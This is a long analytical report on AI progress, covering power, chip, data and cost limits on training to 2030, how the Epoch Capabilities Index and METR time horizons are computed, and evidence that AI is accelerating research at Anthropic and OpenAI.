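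### Power, chips, data and money

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's estimated compute and about 200 times GPT-6 Astra's. Compute would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level to reach it by the end of 2030. The table shows the largest run that each physical limit would allow.

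| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ | 500 to 15,000 times |
| Power, several sites in the US | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Data | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ | 3,000 to 10 million times |
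| Delays between calculations | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ | 150,000 to 5 million times |

The most distant limit on training is delay. Each training step has to wait for the previous one to finish. Companies can process more tokens in each step, but beyond a certain number the extra tokens help less and less.

Epoch AI expected electric power to be the first limit on the growth of training runs. Training Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts, and a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. More efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer runs should reduce the power needed for such a run about 24-fold, to around 6 gigawatts. All US data centres used an average of about 20 gigawatts in 2024.

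Construction has kept up so far. The largest AI data centres now approach one gigawatt, and companies can build one of that size in about two years. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. Working at 40% of full speed for nine months, it could do about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, or 15 times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a single site could handle a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP by early 2029.

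Local opposition is a newer obstacle. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution, and that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Companies can build elsewhere, so these votes don't cap total computing capacity. But large sites with enough power are already scarce, and each refusal adds delay.

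AI chip production has grown quickly, but more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total installed capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That rate will fall towards 2.5-fold unless sales growth speeds up again.

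Epoch AI's 2024 study named high-bandwidth memory as one of the main bottlenecks in chip production, and memory did run short. The market research firm IDC says that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). So far AI companies have outbid makers of phones and computers, but taking the rest of the supply would only double AI's share. Growth beyond that needs new factories or chips that use less memory.

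Data looks less likely to limit training than it did in 2024. At 20 tokens per weight, a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens. The 2024 study estimated that between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion would be available by 2030, counting pictures, video and repeated use of the same text. Reinforcement learning has since let companies use compute to generate training data. Good data could still run short in subjects where no program can check the answers.

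Money may now be the tightest limit. *AI in 2030* expected the chips and buildings for one leading model to cost about $200 billion by the end of the decade, close to 1% of US GDP. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion at an annual rate. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic's spending kept growing at that pace, it would reach about $2.5 trillion a year within three years. All companies' combined investment in AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year.

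### Why growth may slow around 2030

Companies have been able to expand their training runs faster than the world adds chips because each run used only a small share of the total. *AI in 2030* estimated that share at about 2.5% of installed capacity in 2025. If training compute grows fivefold a year and installed capacity grows 2.5-fold, the share doubles every year and reaches 80% in 2030. No company could get that much, because other companies need chips too, and running models for users also requires them.

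The same applies to each company's total. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected growth of 3.4-fold a year for the leading company, combining 2.25-fold growth in the world's supply with 1.5-fold growth in the company's share of it. The growth in share has to end eventually. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their share can still grow. Once it no longer can, Epoch AI argues, continued scaling would require chip production to speed up, and with spending already near $1 trillion a year, that would take dramatic economic changes. Training runs will probably have stopped getting longer by then as well.

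Investors could still pay for that expansion if AI took over a large part of the world's paid work. *AI in 2030* says that leading developers' revenue had been tripling every year and that investment of hundreds of billions of dollars could be justified. It found no single reason why current trends would stop before 2030, but named investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or power as the most credible causes of an earlier slowdown.

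Progress would also continue if compute grew more slowly. Suppose spending stopped growing in 2030, but performance per dollar still rose 1.49-fold a year and algorithms still improved threefold. Effective compute would then grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of fifteenfold, which is 55% of the present pace on the logarithmic scale that matters for scaling laws. Algorithmic progress would slow too if it depends heavily on growing scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 2.2-fold, or 30% of the present pace on the same scale.

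## Whether capability progress sped up in 2024

AI progress sped up in 2024 on two widely used measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon. The computing power behind the largest language models grew about fivefold a year both before and after 2024, so capability could easily have kept improving at its old pace. Both measures come from statistical models, so whether the speed-up is real depends partly on how those models work.

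### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much the better model, and o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older language test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to put all such results on one scale. Each model has an ability $\theta$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $b$ and a slope $a$. The predicted score is

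$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is steep if the benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. An old model took only the easy benchmark and scored 73%, which puts its ability at 1. A new model took only the hard benchmark and also scored 73%, which puts its ability one unit above that benchmark's difficulty. A third model took both, and scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. The 88% puts its ability at 2, and the 27% puts the hard benchmark's difficulty one unit higher, at 3. The new model's ability is therefore 4, three units above the old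 model's, although the two never took the same benchmark.

Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since those would be hard to place. A program searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing 1,324 scores. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary, as is the size of a unit. The ECI sets both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

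The formula also shows why a rise from 2% to 4% can be about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Solving it for ability gives

$$\theta-b=\frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the score. With a slope of 1, a model that scores 2% is 3.89 units below the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 4% is 3.18 below it, a gain of 0.71. Going from 10% to 20% is a gain of 0.81, and going from 50% to 67% is again 0.71. In each case the odds of a correct answer roughly double. They go from 1 to 49 to about 1 to 24 in the first case, and from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4 in the second.

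The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is only roughly true. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. But several Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses pictures, while some Gemini models did the reverse. The method also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model still fails them.

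The fitting doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models had risen roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about 13 ECI points a year, based on their figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If the pace changed in 2024, the change was small enough that a single straight line is still a fair summary.

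### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measure uses fewer tasks but has a natural unit, human working time. Fithian describes the method in detail, which has five steps:

1. METR writes tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as training a classifier. There were 228 in the version that METR used for most of 2026. Each comes with instructions and a program that judges the result.
2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, usually about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
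3. The AI attempts each task several times without help, and the same program judges its results.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success $p$ to the human time $t$, in minutes:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

5. The 50% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which the right-hand side is zero, which is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 4.2 and $\beta$ is 0.6. The horizon is then $2^7$, or 128 minutes. The AI has a 95% chance of succeeding at a four-minute task and a 35% chance of succeeding at a 256-minute one. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is only 26 minutes.

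For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get usable times, often because too few engineers succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Also, an AI with a 50% chance of success at its horizon is closer to reliably solving half the tasks and failing the other half than to succeeding on half its attempts at each task. If attempts were independent, an AI's repeated attempts at a task should all have had the same result in about 60% of cases, but Fithian found that they did in 83%.

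In March 2025, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2019 was seven months. Using a larger task set introduced in January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months, or sevenfold growth a year. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months. By then, the best public models had reached 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

The three figures cover different periods and partly different tasks. The January update raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks at least eight hours long from 14 to 31. METR attributed most of the changes in individual horizons to the new tasks and to chance. Comparing years within one task set is a better test. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first eight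 months of 2025. Progress in 2025 was therefore about 50% faster than the long-run pace.

### The bend in the index

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of 90%. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up less, by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

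Progress on the index was uneven. GPT-4 scored 125.8 when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Thirteen months later, the best model was a newer version of GPT-4 that scored 127.3, a gain of 1.5 points. OpenAI's first reasoning model then scored 135.2 in September 2024, the full version of o1 scored 142.3 in December, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November 2025. The slow year before the speed-up makes it look sharper. How slow that year was is also uncertain, because older models have results on fewer of the benchmarks that separate them well. The uncertainty range for GPT-4 is 114.6 to 132.7, compared with 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro.

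April 2024 is also five months before reasoning models arrived, but they could still have caused the acceleration if they brought a sudden gain in scores as well as a faster pace. A trend made of two connected lines cannot contain a jump, so it can place the change in pace too early. Suppose scores rose by 8 points a year until September 2024, jumped by 3 points, and then rose by 15 points a year. The later line, extended backwards, would meet the earlier one about five months before the jump, in April.

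### Epoch AI's test with eight curves

A bending curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, because it has more numbers to adjust. In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore judged curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. It used four measures of capability:

- the ECI, from March 2022 onwards
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, built from several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, with the same kind of formula as the ECI
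- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves. In the table, $y$ is the score and $t$ is the time in years.

| Curve | Equation | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $y=a+bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | One pace for reasoning models and another for the rest |
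| Line with at most one bend | Slope may change once | Changes suddenly, or not at all |
| Log-augmented line | $y=a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | $y=a+bt+ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $y=a+b(t+t_0)^p$ | Rises at a rate that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $y=a+be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $y=a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Becomes infinite at the date $t_0$ |

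The last two would mean dramatic growth in the time horizon. The score is the logarithm of the time horizon, so if the score grows exponentially, the time horizon's doubling time keeps shrinking.

The test began with just enough early models to fit each curve and measured how far each curve's predictions were from later models' scores. It then added one more model, refitted the curves and repeated the comparison until no later models remained. Epoch AI had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months.

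Companies also release models more often than they used to, which can look like faster progress. Epoch AI repeated the test on four versions of the data, one of which filled in the days between record-setting models with a steady rise. It also checked whether removing observations changed which curve came first, in case the ranking depended on a few models.

Progress sped up on three of the four measures, and this result held for all four versions of the data. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall on those three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the test is good evidence of a speed-up but does not settle its exact size or future course.

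On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and because developers have not focused on training models for those conditions. However, the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change of pace.

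Epoch AI also warns that "reasoning" is a convenient label for several changes. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models use more computation for each answer, and training them to write out their reasoning. The test cannot separate the effects of these changes.

### How much the numbers could be wrong

Time horizon estimates for individual models are very uncertain. Early in 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about five hours. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was about 12 hours. Those two estimates alone would imply a doubling every two months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 allows for anything from almost no progress to a thirteenfold increase, and Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

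The trend is much more reliable than any one point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every task's estimated time were twice its true time, every horizon would double, which would raise the trend line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

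An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend in time horizons. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the engineers who did the short tasks would have needed even more time for the long ones, and horizons measured by a consistent standard would have grown faster than METR reported.

Fithian's analysis suggests that the speed-up on METR's chart is also a speed-up in ability on these tasks, even where the hours are wrong. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI, so a correctly measured horizon would have risen sharply with only a modest gain in ability when leading models crossed that range in about 2023 and 2024. METR's published figures seem to mostly avoid this problem because METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of task length.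 When Fithian estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled it, the result matched METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2=0.996$). Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising evenly for tasks much longer than a day.

### A lasting change or a one-off gain

The faster pace since 2024 might be temporary, because developers cannot keep expanding reinforcement learning as fast as they did at first. Epoch AI's test does not rule this out, since both the jump and the steeper trend afterwards could come from the same rapid expansion.

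ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that this expansion would produce a burst of progress in 2025, with time horizons of around eight hours by August. Instead, progress was somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps, although developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and had also trained several models much larger than GPT-4. That looks more like a change of pace than a single leap.

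Progress sped up again in 2026, to a doubling every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace of capability progress at about twice that of the previous period. The slowdown some people expected had therefore not arrived by late 2026. Progress should have slowed if the gain from reinforcement learning had been running out, but a new cause could have hidden the decline, so the speed-up does not prove that the gain will last.

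### Tasks that a program cannot check

The three measures on which progress sped up all rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in both fields, and developers have deliberately tried to improve their models at them. Epoch AI says the acceleration may therefore be less general than it appears. WeirdML is not among the three, even though programs can check its answers too, so progress may have sped up mainly where developers directed their training, and only on some of the tasks that are easy to check.

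Extending the time horizon to other kinds of work has proved difficult. Fithian describes an attempt by METR to apply it to questions about videos, where the time a person needed was a poor guide to whether an AI would succeed. A question can take a person an hour just because the video is an hour long, even if the question is easy. A later study by Mertens and colleagues found that human time was also a poor guide for a broad range of tasks from ordinary jobs. In such fields a time horizon is not very meaningful, so it cannot show whether progress has sped up.

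METR's November 2026 update includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who considered none of the results clearly useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's new tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

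These results show that models were still weak at some kinds of judgement in late 2026, but a low score doesn't show how fast scores are rising. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Nobody gave these tests to the models of 2022 and 2023 when those models were new, so the record is too short to show whether the pace changed in 2024.

### Benchmark tasks and real research

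METR's chart became well known far beyond AI research, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and business people sharing it as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. That conclusion holds only if METR's tasks resemble real work. A benchmark task comes with complete instructions and a program that checks the result, while a real task may depend on unwritten knowledge or turn out to be the wrong thing to do.

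AI companies have begun to publish figures on how their own agents perform at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running models.

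In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared figures from OpenAI and Google with the horizons that benchmarks imply for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast *AI 2027* was further off, by factors of 111 and 114. For the best models in September, Naam gives a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which put the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

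Some of this gap comes from the method. Naam took the benchmark figures from a conversion of ECI scores into time horizons, not from METR's measurements. In the conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted, each unit of ability multiplies the horizon by about 40, so an error of five ECI points changes the result by a factor of about 2.2. A conversion fitted to the models of 2025 may also be less accurate for the much stronger models of late 2026. Still, only a very large error of this kind could account for a factor of 33.

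The 80% threshold matters more. Naam lists "impossible tasks" among critics' objections, and a few such tasks can have a large effect. The AI in the earlier example had a 50% horizon of 128 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26. If 15% of its real tasks were impossible, perhaps because the data it needed did not exist, it would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all tasks. Its 80% horizon would fall to about 5 minutes, but its 50% horizon would fall only to 85. METR's tasks include few impossible ones, because people have completed most of them.

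The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's result of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of two to three hours, about a tenth of the 27 hours METR reported for the best public models. The human times may not be equivalent either, because METR times engineers it has recruited, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code and would presumably finish the same job sooner. After these adjustments, the horizons probably still differ several-fold, which is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do three or four days of anyone's work.

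Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The figures for longer tasks are evidence against this. The rise from 23% to 46% is a gain of 1.05 in log-odds. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.6, as in the earlier example, that gain corresponds to 1.75 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. This is close to METR's 3.6 months. However, a different slope would give a different answer, and researchers may have given their agents harder tasks as the models improved.

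The length of the jobs OpenAI's agents can do therefore seems to have grown about as fast as the benchmarks suggest, while their reliability on short jobs improved slowly. Neither company's figures go back to 2024, so they cannot show whether progress on real work sped up when progress on the benchmarks did.

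## Whether AI is now speeding up AI research

AI companies are handing more of their research to their own models. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Only thousands of people work on the most advanced models, but a company can run many copies of a model at once, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. If these automated researchers helped to build better models, which then did more research, progress could keep getting faster.

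### The feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages:

1. A more capable model does more research work.
2. More research work adds to the total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
3. More research effort produces a more capable model.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on the strength of all three stages. Suppose each doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) brings $a$ doublings of research labour. Each doubling of labour brings $b$ doublings of research effort, and $b$ is below 1 if experiments have to wait for chips. Each doubling of total research effort so far brings $c$ doublings of effective compute.

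Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each doubling of effective compute takes $2^{1/c}$ times as much effort as the one before. Meanwhile, the effort available each month grows by a factor of $2^{ab}$. The time needed for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

$$2^{1/c-ab}$$

Progress accelerates if this factor is below 1, which requires $abc>1$.

For example, if $a=1.5$, $b=0.5$ and $c=2$, the product is 1.5 and the factor is 0.84. If one doubling takes six months, the next takes five and the one after that just over four. If a shortage of chips lowers $b$ to 0.3, the product falls to 0.9 and each doubling takes about 4% longer than the one before.

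Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reduce the same question to whether a single number, the returns to software research, is above one. They also consider the time needed to train each new model, a limit that this formula leaves out.

The formula assumes that computing power stays fixed, but in practice computing power is growing, so progress can continue even if the product is below one. AI can also make research much faster without starting a loop that accelerates by itself. For example, AI could double the pace of research once, and the pace could then stay at that level.

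### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, which published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

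METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. It based this estimate partly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the METR team was not unanimous.

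| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa writes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower with other developers' models: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

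METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this implies that without AI, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but it could not publish the details.

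Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. He argued that the redacted details could help other companies go faster. METR took no payment for the work. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

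Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important point, how much of the speed-up is due to AI. It is easier to check that the pace doubled, because METR published its AECI chart and the public index also shows that Anthropic's progress sped up.

Anthropic's estimate was similar. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from data in that version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

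### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. Progress in effective compute comes from training compute and from better software. On a logarithmic scale, let compute contribute $k$ a year and software $s$. If total progress doubles while compute grows as before, software must improve

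$$\frac{2(k+s)-k}{s}=2+\frac{k}{s}$$

times as fast. If the two contributions are equal, that is three times. With Epoch AI's estimates of fivefold growth in compute and threefold algorithmic progress a year, it is about 3.5 times. Cotra puts it at 2.5 to 3, and uses 2 to 3 in the next step because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of their product. To double or triple output with the same compute, labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

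This result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the overall pace has risen only 1.4-fold and compute and software contribute equally, software has to improve 1.8 times as fast, and researchers have to be only about 3.2 times as productive.

Anthropic's staff said in October that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which is close to Cotra's figure. But they answered by voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, its wording and its coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

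Counts of finished work have problems too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Even if researchers can set up an experiment ten times as fast, they may still have to wait for chips to run it.

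Davidson examined how the assessment changes the estimates for each stage of the loop. Anthropic's research labour seems to have grown a great deal while AECI scores rose by as much as they previously had in about two years, so $a$ is larger than Davidson had thought. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute. This is evidence against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra labour hardly helps, but it doesn't rule out the more moderate view that a shortage of compute caps progress at several times today's pace. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific ones.

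Some of the speed-up may have come from research yielding more than expected, which would make $c$ larger. If AI didn't cause the faster progress, the estimate of $c$ has to be higher still, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster. Davidson concludes that an accelerating loop has become more likely but "could still go either way".

### One jump and a milder rise

The rise in Anthropic's scores may partly be a single jump. In spring 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above its earlier models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at this model and a new trend after it. The new trend was 1.63 times as steep as the old one, or 1.69 times if the change of pace started ten weeks after the jump. METR's evidence counts against a jump with no change of pace afterwards, but a jump followed by a milder increase in pace also fits the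 scores well.

If the pace has doubled for good, the next two years will bring as much progress as four years did before. If it has risen 1.63-fold after a one-off jump, they will bring about 3.3 years' worth. dprkay guesses that the pace is now about double the old one but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. The scores' margins of error may be too large to tell which of these is right.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump may have come from an unusually large amount of compute. Leaked information indicated that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus. If extra compute caused the jump, later models might return to a slower pace. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster, which counts against this explanation, but dprkay suspects that METR meant only the steeper trend and not the jump.

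*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong comments begun in 2024, offers another explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. According to the comments, the general speed-up of 2024 was really a speed-up at OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores kept to their earlier pace until late 2025, then began rising about twice as fast, as OpenAI's had. Both companies may therefore have had the same one-time increase in pace from large-scale reinforcement learning, but at different times. In 2024, AI agents were far too weak to have caused OpenAI's acceleration.

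This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, since some of them had sped up earlier. METR also thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025, so the two accounts partly agree about how the acceleration started. They differ about why it lasted, because METR attributes most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI, for reasons it could not publish.

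Hiring may also have contributed. Of the 11 researchers METR quoted, by dprkay's count, one called hiring the biggest factor and another called it one of the two biggest.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, can show progress without relying on benchmarks. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted trend lines that fall by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The later decline is about seven times as fast, or four to ten times depending on how they fit the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

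Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting new transformative abilities to appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. One of OpenAI's recent models had a loss of 0.76. If the new pace lasts, getting from there to 0.70 would take less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the old pace.

AI may have found some of the improvements behind the faster decline, but it was doing little research on its own when the decline began. In March, AI completed only 1% of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision, and OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. The models released around then relied on earlier research. AI may still have contributed to the start of the decline, since people may already have had a lot of help from it, but it is a more plausible cause of the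 continued decline later in the year.

The timing better fits gw's explanation that OpenAI had a backlog of research done by humans. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, the code name for a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2 Astra or a model that shared its pretraining followed five to six months later. The largest training runs usually take three to four months, so OpenAI had time to train a larger model with the same improvements.

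The loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.76 about three and a half years later, an average of 0.043 a year. If OpenAI had applied its improvements evenly, the loss would have fallen about twice as fast as it actually did before February 2026, and about a quarter as fast as it did afterward. A delay in applying research could therefore produce a sharp bend even if people had been making discoveries at a steady pace, though this doesn't show that the pace was steady.

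OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The change came with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. The new tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary, so it usually splits a text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Suppose a model splits a text into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, for a total loss of 225. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 225 tokens and the model predicts the whole text equally well, the total loss stays at 225 but the average rises to 1.0.

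Such a change could have made progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was. It would not explain why the loss fell so steeply two years later, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again, to one with shorter tokens.

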